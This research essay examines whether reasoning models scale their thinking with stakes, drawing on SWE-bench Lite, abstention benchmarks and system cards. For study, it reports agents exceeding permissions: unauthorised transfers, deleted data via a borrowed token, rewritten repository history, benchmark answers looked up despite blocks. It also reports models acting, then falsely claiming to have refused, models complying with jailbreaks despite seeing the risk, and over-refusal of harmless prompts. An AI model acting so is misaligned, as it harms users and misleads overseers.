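A further task tested anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Students offered the larger bonus took 24% longer, but the irrelevant number influenced them just as much. Lieder and Griffiths use resource rationality to explain anchoring, proposing that people start from a first guess and adjust it only until more adjustment isn't worth the time. Higher stakes should then reduce the bias, so Enke and colleagues reject that explanation based on their results. They suggest that most of these tasks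 require looking at the problem the right way, which extra effort doesn't easily make people do. The Cognitive Reflection Test may be an exception because people can easily disprove the tempting answer once they check it.

A 39% increase in time for a bonus 100 times larger fits the theory, which predicts a slow increase if each extra minute helps less than the one before. The students may still have stopped too soon. Within each bonus level, an extra minute on a question went with about one more percentage point of accuracy. The researchers paid for one of two questions, chosen at random, so a correct answer was worth $65 on average and one percentage point was worth 65 cents. The median student's income was $120 a month, or 75 cents an hour assuming 160 hours of work. If the extra minute caused the improvement, it paid almost as much as an hour's work, yet no student used all 100 minutes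 available.

That assumption may not hold, because students who took longer may have differed in other ways. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students may have found the effort unpleasant, been overconfident, or believed that more thinking wouldn't help. On the abstract tasks, that last belief would have been about right, since the larger bonus led students to think for about one to two and a half minutes longer per question but didn't measurably improve their performance.

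## Does a habit learned from difficulty carry over to stakes?

The students in Nairobi thought longer when a question was worth more money, although nobody had trained them to. Reasoning models learned how long to think from rewards that treated every error alike. The models may have learned a general habit of taking care, which would extend to dangerous steps, or they may have learned only to think longer about questions that look hard.

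When all errors are equally harmful, as in training on mathematics, a model that thinks longest where an error is most likely behaves exactly like one that thinks longest where the expected harm is greatest. Such training therefore can't reward one habit over the other. The two models behave differently only when some errors do more harm than others, as when an agent can delete a production table.

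### Why the habit might carry over

A model can't respond to stakes unless it recognises them, and language models are fairly good at this. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models and people four questions at a time and asked them to pick the one where a mistake would have the worst consequences and the one where it would matter least. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the ranking from the models' choices correlated at 0.71 with the ranking from 25 people's choices. Agreement rose as the researchers pooled more judgements from either the models or the people, so some of the remaining gap is noise in individual judgements.

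There is also evidence that a model represents stakes internally while it answers. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) describes a "high-stakes direction" in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Adding this direction on harmless prompts, such as a user asking whether to take a 20-minute walk or do some stretching, made the answers more cautious and hesitant. Subtracting it on high-stakes prompts made them more confident and directive. Such a signal could also affect how long a model thinks, but the experiment looked only at the tone and content of its answers.

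Safety training might also make a model more careful, since learning to refuse harmful requests gives it practice in thinking about harm. But, as with RAPO, that practice mostly concerns what the user wants, so it may not help an agent that is carrying out an innocent request badly.

The clearest evidence that habits about length can spread to other subjects comes from Toggle, the method that alternated between phases with and without a token budget during Kimi K2.5's training. In the budgeted phase, a correct answer that runs over budget earns no reward if the model usually solves the problem. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot used only mathematics and programming tasks for this training. The model then also wrote less on graduate-level science questions and on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its accuracy fell only slightly.

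### Why it might not

Toggle's result also supports the opposite expectation, because the habit that carried over was brevity. Moonshot observed that the training substantially reduced repeated checks and mechanical calculations. Checking again mostly wastes tokens on a mathematics problem that the model reliably solves, but it may be the most useful thinking the model does before it deletes something. If brevity carries over to new kinds of task but sensitivity to danger doesn't, training will make a model hastier on steps that are easy but dangerous.

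A habit of brevity can also persist where it does harm. Moonshot introduced the alternating phases because models trained under rigid budgets often kept their reasoning short on complex problems, even when they later had extra tokens to use.

Moving from algebra to chemistry is also a smaller change than moving from difficulty to stakes. A model could recognize an easy question in either subject by the same signs, such as an answer that comes quickly and passes a check. To judge stakes, it has to consider something else, such as what a command will affect, and exam questions give it no practice at that.

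The reward also doesn't train the model to think more when the stakes are higher. It can favour less thinking on an easy step however much harm an error would do, as in the earlier example of a deletion that goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts.

Training on realistic coding tasks could even remove a general habit of thinking longer about dangerous things, which training on mathematics would leave intact. No mathematics problem is dangerous, so the habit is never penalized there. But a collection of coding tasks may include an easy bug in a permission check. A model that thinks longer about that bug because of the danger is penalized for the extra length every time and almost never gains any reward from it. With enough such tasks, training would remove the habit.

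### Thinking length and severity on SWE-bench Lite

He and colleagues tested this question directly on the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite, sorted by consequence into three classes. The main labels came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model that was given each bug's known fix and rated the consequences as low for 60 tasks, medium for 196 and high for 44. The researchers then compared these labels with how much five reasoning models thought on the tasks.

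Stakes and difficulty were almost unrelated in this set. The correlation was −0.10 with the main labels, −0.11 with labels based on the bug report alone, and +0.05 with labels from simple keyword rules. On 75 tasks that people had labelled, it was −0.07, although a sample of that size can detect only correlations stronger than about 0.23. A model whose thinking length depended only on difficulty should therefore think for about as long, on average, on high-stakes bugs as on low-stakes ones.

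| Model | Tasks | Token limit | Correlation between thinking and stakes | Extra thinking on high-stakes tasks, compared with low | Tasks that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 4,096 | +0.002 | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 16,000 | +0.203 | 20.5% | Not given |
| o4-mini | 171 | 12,000 | +0.239 | 31.4% | Not given |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 300 | 8,192 | Not given | Not given | 99.3% |
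| DeepSeek-R1 | 171 | 24,000 | Weak and not significant on the tasks it finished | Not given | 54% |

We can learn little from the last two models, because trace length can't vary with stakes or anything else when nearly every trace stops at the same limit. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached its limit on all but two of the 300 tasks. DeepSeek-R1 reached a limit of 8,192 tokens on 92% of tasks, and it still reached a limit almost three times as high on more than half.

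Of the three remaining models, Qwen3-8B varied how long it thought, but the length had no relationship with the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini both thought somewhat longer when the stakes were higher, and this is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008 and p = 0.002). With 171 tasks, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.05 and 0.35 for Claude and between 0.09 and 0.38 for o4-mini. The stakes account for only about 4% of the variation in Claude's ranking of tasks by thinking length, and 6% for o4-mini.

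He and colleagues call this response "weak but inadequate". Whether it is inadequate depends on how much more thinking would help. In the earlier calculation, every 1,000 tokens halved the chance of error, so each doubling of the stakes justified another 1,000 tokens. For a task that would otherwise get 4,000 tokens, a 20.5% increase is 820 tokens, less than even one doubling would justify. Silent data corruption is surely more than twice as bad as a badly formatted message, so by that standard Claude increased its thinking much too little.

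But the calculation assumes that more thinking makes success more likely. When He and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 larger thinking budgets on a sample of these tasks, its success rate did not consistently improve. Thinking longer about a serious bug is worthwhile only if it helps fix the bug. So although thinking length followed stakes weakly, the results don't show that these models would have done better if it had followed them more closely.

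### Other explanations for the increase

Difficulty probably doesn't explain why Claude and o4-mini thought longer about high-stakes bugs. On the main labels, those bugs were very slightly easier than the rest, so a model that followed only difficulty would have thought slightly less about them. Adjusting for difficulty would probably make the two correlations a little stronger, but He and colleagues did not report such an adjustment. Their measure of difficulty also comes from 16 other systems, which may not struggle with the same bugs as Claude or o4-mini, and the relationship between stakes and difficulty may differ in the sample of 171.

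More seriously, the high-stakes bug reports may also be harder to work through. A low-stakes report may concern a misspelt message, while a high-stakes one may concern a database migration, with a longer description and more code to follow. A model could think 20% longer about the migration because of this extra material, without giving any weight to the danger. He and colleagues reported no control for the length of the report either. Comparing reports of similar length would help, but it would be better to keep the report the same and change only the stakes.

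The severity labels may also hide part of the response to stakes, because different models label the same tasks differently. When the researchers gave the same instructions to a DeepSeek model, it chose the same class as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only 48% of tasks (kappa 0.18). It rated 55% of the tasks high severity, compared with Qwen's 15%. Some of this disagreement comes from different cutoffs, since two models can rank tasks in a similar order but differ on how severe a task must be to count as high. But even when the DeepSeek model and GPT-4o scored severity from 0 to 100, their scores correlated at only 0.50.

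Noisy labels make any real relationship look weaker. If the main labels are about as reliable as that correlation suggests, the true correlation between thinking and stakes would be about 1.4 times the measured one, or roughly 0.29 for Claude and 0.34 for o4-mini. This correction would not change the result for Qwen3-8B, whose correlation was practically zero.

The labels have some connection with how software maintainers treated the bugs. Maintainers sometimes backport a fix, or copy it into older versions that people still use, and they tend to do this for serious problems. They had backported 8% of the fixes for low-stakes bugs, 21% for medium and 42% for high. Differences between projects may explain part of that pattern, because some projects backport much more than others. A comparison within projects pointed the same way but was too small to rule out chance.

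These tasks also differ from the steps that worry people who use agents. The labels describe a whole bug report, and the harm would occur only if someone deployed a wrong fix. A model could reasonably expect tests and a reviewer to come first. But when an agent sends a deletion command, the harm may follow within seconds. Models might respond more strongly to such immediate danger, and a study of whole bug reports would miss that.

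All five models date from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked within a fixed thinking budget. Current Claude models choose how much to think, and their developers have had another year to train that choice. Two of the 2025 models showed small increases, so it is plausible that newer ones respond more to stakes, but another year of rewards for brevity could equally have weakened the response.

### Recognising stakes and acting on them

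A model might fail to think longer about a dangerous bug because it hasn't detected the danger. He et al. tested how much a bug report reveals by having language models predict the bug's severity class before anyone had attempted a fix. The models received only the report's text and any file paths it mentioned.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated 39 of the 44 high-stakes tasks high and the other five medium. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 23 high and 21 medium. If Qwen had assigned its low ratings at random, eight or nine of the 44 would have received one, but none did. Across six sets of tasks, Qwen rated none of 110 high-stakes tasks low. Of these, 94 concerned software, and the rest involved database queries, financial questions and mathematics.

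These figures somewhat overstate how well the predictors did. Qwen avoided underrating dangerous tasks partly by overrating others, since more than half of the SWE-bench Lite tasks it rated high were medium according to the main labels. Qwen also produced those labels, with access to the known fix, so the test partly measured whether the model agreed with itself. Qwen rated none of the three high-stakes mathematics problems high.

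Claude's predictions are more informative because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models whose thinking the researchers measured. When asked about severity, it rated every high-stakes task above the lowest class, but it thought only about a fifth longer when working on high-stakes bugs than on low-stakes ones. Its underrating of nearly half the high-stakes tasks may partly explain this small difference. But the length of its thinking barely reflected even the stakes it did identify.

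Language models also adjust their judgement when the same bug appears in a different setting. He and colleagues took 100 of the tasks and told two models that the software was part of a hobby project, an internal business tool, a payment service or an industrial control system. The average severity ratings, out of 100, rose at each step:

| Declared setting | DeepSeek's rating | GPT-4o's rating |
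|---|---|---|
| Personal hobby project | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Internal business tool, with human review | 26.2 | 28.4 |
| Payment-processing service | 50.6 | 34.2 |
| Safety-critical industrial control system | 64.7 | 42.5 |

The bug report and its fix were the same in every row, so only the declared setting can explain the increase. GPT-4o's rating never fell as the setting became more dangerous on 90% of tasks, compared with 71% for DeepSeek. But GPT-4o's increase was much smaller, and it rated a bug in an industrial control system only about 15 points above the same bug in a hobby project.

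In each of these tests, the researchers asked the model to judge severity. Nobody asks an agent how bad a mistake would be when it is fixing a bug or clearing disk space. To find out whether the stakes still affect how much it thinks, the researchers would have had to give a reasoning model the same bug to fix in all four settings and count its thinking tokens, but they collected only severity ratings.

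### The same question with a different penalty

Other researchers have kept the question the same and changed the penalty for a wrong answer. They measured whether models chose to answer, not how long they thought. But because the difficulty is fixed, any change in behaviour is a response to the declared stakes.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt stated the points earned for a right answer and lost for a wrong one, and the model could refuse for zero points. When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the model should answer only if it is at least 89% sure, because 0.89 × 1 is about equal to 0.11 × 8. When a right answer earns 8 and a wrong one loses 1, the model should always answer, because even a blind guess gains points on average.

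The table, with figures from the fuller version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gives the share of graduate-level science questions that three models refused.

| Points for right / wrong | Best policy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | Refuse everything | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 / −8 | Answer if at least 89% sure | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 / −4 | Answer if at least 80% sure | 4% | 16% | 4% |
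| 4 / −1 | Answer everything | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 / −1 | Answer everything | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 / 0 | Answer everything | 1% | 2% | 2% |

All three models refused more often as the penalty grew, so declared stakes did affect them. But only Claude changed its behaviour much, and even Claude answered 58% of the questions when answering could not earn a point. GPT-4o got about half of these questions right, yet it refused only 6% of them when a wrong answer lost 8 points. Refusing every question would have scored zero, but GPT-4o averaged −3.21, barely better than the −3.34 it averaged when it wasn't told about the penalty.

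The models could do the necessary arithmetic. In a second task, they faced four identical boxes, one of which held a prize, under the same scoring rules. With no science to work out, they refused between 93% and 100% of the time when opening a box was a losing bet. The researchers read 100 of the models' written answers to each task and found that the models had calculated the expected value in 95 of the answers about boxes, but in only 4 of the answers to ordinary questions.

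In the other 96, the models relied on intuition, which could also make them too cautious. In one example, a model was 95% sure of its answer and would gain 1 point if right or lose 8 if wrong. It decided that the potential loss outweighed the gain, even though answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average.

Splitting the decision into three separate requests helped considerably. The model answered the question, then stated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer under the scoring rules. With a penalty of 8 points, GPT-4o's score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Putting the same three steps into one prompt gave no consistent benefit. The models apparently had the necessary skills but seldom combined them while working on a hard question. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could judge how severe a bug was but hardly changed how long it thought about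 fixing it.

These models are old, and three of them never wrote a separate reasoning trace. The researchers found that two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate requests on the high-penalty science questions.

Newer models have not clearly improved. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost from 0 to 100. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose.

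The models' stated confidence contained useful information that they didn't act on. Applying the formula to the confidence stated by DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning version raised its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.61 to −0.03 at penalties of 10 or more. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Giving a model a confidence threshold instead of a penalty can work. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when it was told to be more confident before answering, and also when its confidence, measured beforehand, was lower. A model given a threshold only has to compare its confidence with that number, while a model given a penalty also has to work out what the threshold should be. That extra step may be where the other models went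 wrong, though no experiment gave the same model both kinds of instruction.

Larger stakes can even make a model's decisions worse. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) multiplied the hypothetical payoffs in choice tasks by 10, 100 and 1,000. It scored how consistent a model's choices were, with 1 meaning that they fit a single set of preferences perfectly. For choices involving risk, a Qwen model scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.80 at the three larger payoffs, all significantly below its score with the original payoffs. A careful decision-maker's choices should not become less consistent when more money is involved.

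In practice, nobody gives an agent a points table, so it has to judge the consequences for itself. Lei and colleagues tested this with 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer because they lacked information or contained a false premise. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises each wrong answer according to how serious the mistake would be. They compared a plain prompt with one that reminded the model it could refuse and one that told it to weigh the potential risk before answering.

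| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder that it may refuse | Instruction to weigh the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The reminder helped all four models. The instruction to weigh the risk helped two of them about as much, but barely helped the other two. Lei and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to estimate the cost of a mistake from a single question. The models agreed well with people when they compared four questions side by side, but an agent about to run a command has no such set to compare it with.

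Turning on thinking didn't make these models more careful either. With the reminder in place, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 61% of the answerable questions without thinking and 77% at high effort. But on the other half, which it should have declined, its correct refusals fell from 79% to 63%. Its overall score rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73. MiMo V2.5 showed the same pattern, but its correct refusals fell further, from 82% to 58%, and its overall score fell from 0.75 to 0.69.

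## Does more thinking make consequential actions safer?

Thinking made GPT-5.6 Luna better at answering questions but worse at declining the ones it should have declined. The effect of thinking on an agent's safety may also depend on what the situation requires. If a user asks for something harmful, the model should refuse. More often the user asks for something ordinary, such as a bug fix, and the model should do it without breaking anything, which may mean looking up an address or stopping to ask. Most research on thinking and safety concerns refusals, but the PocketOS agent was doing a routine task and had no harmful request to refuse.

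### Refusing harmful requests

The strongest evidence that thinking helps comes from requests whose harmful aim isn't obvious. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, each presented in two ways. A text either stated the request outright or implied it across several passages that the model had to combine. Their safety ratio is the share of responses that an automated judge rated as not fully carrying out the request. The models averaged at least 95% when the request was stated. When they had to infer it, they averaged 55% if they saw only the relevant passages and 42% if those passages were scattered through 64,000 tokens of other text.

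More thinking recovered much of this loss for gpt-oss-120b. Across context lengths, its safety ratio on implied requests rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The low-effort figure can't be a plain average of the three lengths in the main test, since even a score of zero at the middle length would give 28%. The results for the shortest and longest texts are easier to interpret, and they also improve with effort:

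| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

The reasoning traces suggest that more thinking may improve safety by helping a model recognise harmful aims. At low effort, the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 311 characters of reasoning and failed to recognise the harmful aim in 72.7% of its responses. At high effort, it averaged 3,884 characters and the failure rate fell to 13.0%. Fu and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove that better recognition caused the improvement.

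The facts that make a deletion dangerous may be spread over several files, none of them alarming by itself, and an agent that thinks for only a sentence or two may never connect them. Longer thinking may help the agent notice, for example, that a storage volume is shared, but the agent still has to decide what to do about it.

Fu and colleagues also didn't measure how often gpt-oss refused harmless requests at each effort level, so the model may have become more reluctant to answer in general. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give some reason to suspect this. They gave gpt-oss-20b and three other open models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, with thinking on and off. Depending on the model and type of prompt, the usual decision to refuse or comply stayed the same on 70% to 97% of prompts. No model improved on both types. With thinking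 on, gpt-oss-20b refused more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones, while Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied more often with both.

The decision to refuse or comply also seems to form early. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first thinking token. It predicted, with a balanced accuracy of up to 88% (chance would be 50%), whether the final response would be a refusal. The first word alone predicted almost nothing. The researchers then cut reasoning traces off after the first fifth and generated eight final responses from each, which usually agreed on whether to refuse. Many traces swung between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply, but about 74% of these swings came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

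Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision is not a fault when the prompt is plainly harmful. Their results may also be compatible with those of Fu and colleagues, because thinking may help a model work out what a request amounts to but may add little once that is clear.

The effect of thinking also varies with model size within one family. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,128 harmful queries to Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking made the answers of the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) riskier. In the mid-sized models, it led to more refusals and made answers less risky and harder to put into practice. In the largest model (235 billion parameters), thinking raised the risk again. Gao and colleagues attribute this increase to an "always-help" tendency in the largest model, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

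These results seem to conflict with Ri and colleagues' finding that thinking made Qwen3-8B, a model near the middle of the range, more compliant. Ri and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts, which may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues used only harmful queries, so their results can't show whether the safer mid-sized models also refused more harmless requests.

Recognising harm doesn't always lead a model to refuse. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,000 prompts designed to get around safety training and examined the reasoning behind the unsafe answers. In nearly 80% of those they analysed, the model had identified the risk and then overridden its own judgement. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. In 57% to 59% of these reversals, depending on the model, it decided that adding a warning was enough. In most of the others,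 it reinterpreted the request as innocent.

If Ri and colleagues are right that the outcome is often decided early, some of this reasoning may only rationalise a decision to comply. Either way, the model had identified the danger and still complied. An agent that thinks long enough to identify a database as live could also proceed despite the risk.

### Thinking longer about serious bugs

For ordinary tasks, the most direct test is the budget sweep by He and colleagues, which varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 could spend thinking about 80 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite:

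| Thinking budget (tokens) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.0% |
| 2,048 | 6.4% |
| 4,096 | 10.0% |
| 8,192 | 15.0% |
| 16,000 | 10.0% |

The success rate was the same at the smallest budget and the largest, which was almost 16 times as big. The differences at the budgets in between could easily be chance. With 80 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 10% at every budget would usually score between 4% and 16%. With so few tasks, the test could also have missed a real gain of a few percentage points.

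Success rates count every failure equally, so longer thinking could also have made some dangerous failures harmless without changing any number in the table.

DeepSeek-R1 solved one of 80 tasks with a cap of 4,096 tokens and still only seven with a cap of 24,000. Part of that gain probably came from having room to finish its reasoning, since most of its traces on these bug reports were longer than 8,192 tokens. It solved none of the high-severity tasks at any cap.

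Repeated attempts helped Claude much more than longer thinking did. In a related experiment with a fixed thinking budget, it solved 14.2% of tasks with one attempt and 37.0% with eight, where a task counted as solved if any attempt worked. Claude could fix many bugs that it missed the first time. But an agent that runs a deletion command on a live system can't rely on retries, because its first attempt takes effect.

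### More checking, and more ways around a problem

Agents with tools can use extra effort to check their work as well as to think. Sun and colleagues compared eight models at the lowest and highest reasoning levels on two sets of agent tasks, using Claude Sonnet 5 to label what the models did. On software repairs, all eight models did more checking at the highest level. On the command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On those it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

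A check is useful only if it tests for the right problem. In one command-line task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's test of that limit. The low-effort run passed. GLM-5.2 made a more destructive mistake while cleaning up a code repository. At maximum effort it checked its work more than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit (a saved set of changes) that it had to preserve. Its lower-effort run passed.

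Each comparison has only one run per effort level, so they don't show that high effort makes such mistakes more common. But GLM-5.2's run shows that a model can do a lot of checking and still take a destructive action. Rewriting the history of a shared repository can wipe out other people's work, and tests of the current code may not reveal the loss.

GPT-5.6 Sol also looked up answers more often at higher effort. In the original version of the software-repair benchmark, the repository's history sometimes contained the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. The researchers then removed the history and blocked most network access. Sol still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions stopped these attempts. Its success rate at xhigh was 77.3% in the original version and 59.1% in the corrected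 one.

A developer with a real bug would often want an agent to read the project's history, but doing so in a benchmark defeats the purpose of the test. The change suggests that a high-effort agent explores more routes to its goal, including some that the people in charge did not intend. The PocketOS agent also found an unintended route when it used an access token from elsewhere on the user's machine. Nobody has reported whether a lower effort level would have made it less likely to look for such a route.

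At high effort, Claude also tends to work longer before checking in with a person than it does at low effort. Anthropic describes effort as setting how thorough and certain Claude needs to be before it considers a task finished.

Either habit could prevent a mistake with the wrong database, but the high-effort agent also does more before anyone sees its work. On software repairs that it solved at every effort level, Sol made almost twice as many model calls at xhigh as at low. If every call carried the same small risk of irreversible damage, the xhigh run would be nearly twice as likely to cause it, and extra care would have to cut the risk per call almost in half to make that run as safe as the one at low. Many of the added calls are probably harmless reads and tests, which would make the real increase smaller. Researchers would have to count harmful actions over whole runs to measure it.

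Anthropic also advises users to look first at the context they provided when Claude gets something wrong. This advice fits the case of the wrong database address, where the agent lacks a fact. Anthropic recommends higher effort when Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and a more capable model when Claude had the relevant context, clearly tried, and still failed.

### Acting first and refusing afterwards

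*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether agents stop when they should. Each of its 263 pairs has one simulated workplace task that an agent should complete and a nearly identical one that it should not. For the second, the agent should refuse or ask for clarification because a single detail has changed, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

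The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions of a task right in 59.5% of pairs. A model that completed the version it should have was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other.

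When the agent should have stopped, its run ended in one of four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and refused or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back but never clearly refused or asked | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without refusing | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

Liu and colleagues consider the last outcome the most dangerous, because the user receives false assurance about an action the agent has already taken. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the runs where it should have declined to change something, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing but then made unauthorised $500 transfers. Three models tried to send $5 million, failing only because the simulated account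 held too little money.

More thinking can prevent a harmful action only if it happens before the action. An agent that thinks at length after cancelling a customer's flight can write a better reply, but the customer still has no seat. A higher effort level does not guarantee that the extra thinking comes before the irreversible step.

Missing information explains only some of the failures. In tasks where the problem emerged during the run, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output. In principle, more thought about that output could have helped. But some agents stated the problem and carried on, much like the models that Mao and colleagues studied. GPT-5.4 read a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

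The benchmark also gives some evidence about stakes. Half the tasks asked the agent to make a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the other half asked only for a report or an analysis. An agent that took more care when it could do damage should refuse more often in the first group. The models refused or asked for clarification in 63.0% of the runs where they should have declined to make a change, and in 62.0% of those where they should have declined to give a report. The two groups contain different tasks, so this comparison is less controlled than one that varies only the consequences of the same task. Still, there is no sign that the models were more cautious when asked to make a change.

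Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and did not compare effort levels, so their results don't show whether more thinking would reduce these failures. Higher effort might help an agent notice contradictory records before it acts. But a request for clarification counts as a success in AgentAbstain, and Anthropic says that Claude asks sooner at low effort, so a low-effort agent might do better on tasks with a missing instruction.

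### Destructive actions in system cards

AI companies test their models for destructive behaviour and publish results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model was at times "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, taking risky actions without asking permission. The PocketOS deletion in April involved the same model. By May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reported that reckless and destructive actions were substantially rarer than with Opus 4.7.

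More capable models still have this problem. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that Mythos 5 was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. If so, extra thinking that only helped the model recognise such actions as transgressive would add little, because it already did.

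According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests, including unauthorised transactions and actions that lose data. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results from a related test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

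All these results compare one model with another, and none gives the rate of destructive actions at each effort level or with thinking on and off. The contents list of the Opus 4.6 card includes a section on how reasoning effort affects a search benchmark, but neither that card nor the Opus 4.8 card lists an equivalent section for risky actions. The improvements from one model to the next could come from better judgement, training against particular kinds of damage, or a change in how much the models think.

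A breakdown by effort level could change how people read OpenAI's 48% figure in particular. That figure describes GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that tried to look up the answer online about seven times as often at xhigh effort as at low. If Sol also exceeds its permissions more often at higher effort, a single rate would understate the risk for users who choose the highest settings and overstate it for those who choose the lowest.

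## Can stakes be built into the budget?

Developers can build stakes into the budget by using a scheduler outside the model to give high-stakes tasks more computation, instructing the model to think before an irreversible step, or training it with a reward that penalizes serious errors more heavily. Schedulers have the most direct evidence, although most of that evidence concerns forms of computation other than longer thinking.

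### Scheduling by predicted stakes

The scheduler that He and colleagues built ranks tasks by the stakes that a small language model predicts from the bug reports. It starts every task at the lowest level of computation, then works down the ranking, upgrading tasks until the budget runs out. It needs only a ranking, so nobody has to quantify the harm from each failure or retrain the model.

To test it, the researchers used the published results of 16 coding systems on the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite. The four weakest systems represented the lower level and the four strongest the higher level. Every method could move 75 tasks, or 25%, to the higher level.

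| Basis for choosing the upgrades | Success on high-stakes tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Measured difficulty | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Chance | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Predicted difficulty | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| Stakes predicted by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.9% | 17.4% |
| Stakes predicted by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.1% | 18.4% |
| Stakes labels based on the known fix | 58.5% | 18.7% |

Using Qwen's predictions, the scheduler solved about 14 more high-stakes bugs than random upgrading did, and about 13 fewer of the others. How much this helps depends on how much worse high-stakes failures are. With weights of 0, 1 and 2 for low-, medium- and high-stakes failures, the total loss was 9% lower than with random upgrading. It was 6% lower with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and 19% lower with weights of 0, 1 and 5.

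He and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, a 21.8% reduction compared with routing by measured difficulty. But that method upgraded the 75 hardest tasks, all of which were among the 76 that no system had solved, so the upgrades could not help. Predicted difficulty is a fairer comparison because a real scheduler could use it, and the reduction compared with that method was about 6%.

The main objection is that an upgrade in this test meant using a stronger system rather than more thinking. The researchers therefore ran a controlled version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, keeping the prompt and the thinking budget fixed. Selected tasks got eight attempts and the rest got one. Selecting tasks by predicted stakes gave a total loss of 83.0 on 127 tasks, compared with 91.9 for random selection and 102.0 for selection by difficulty.

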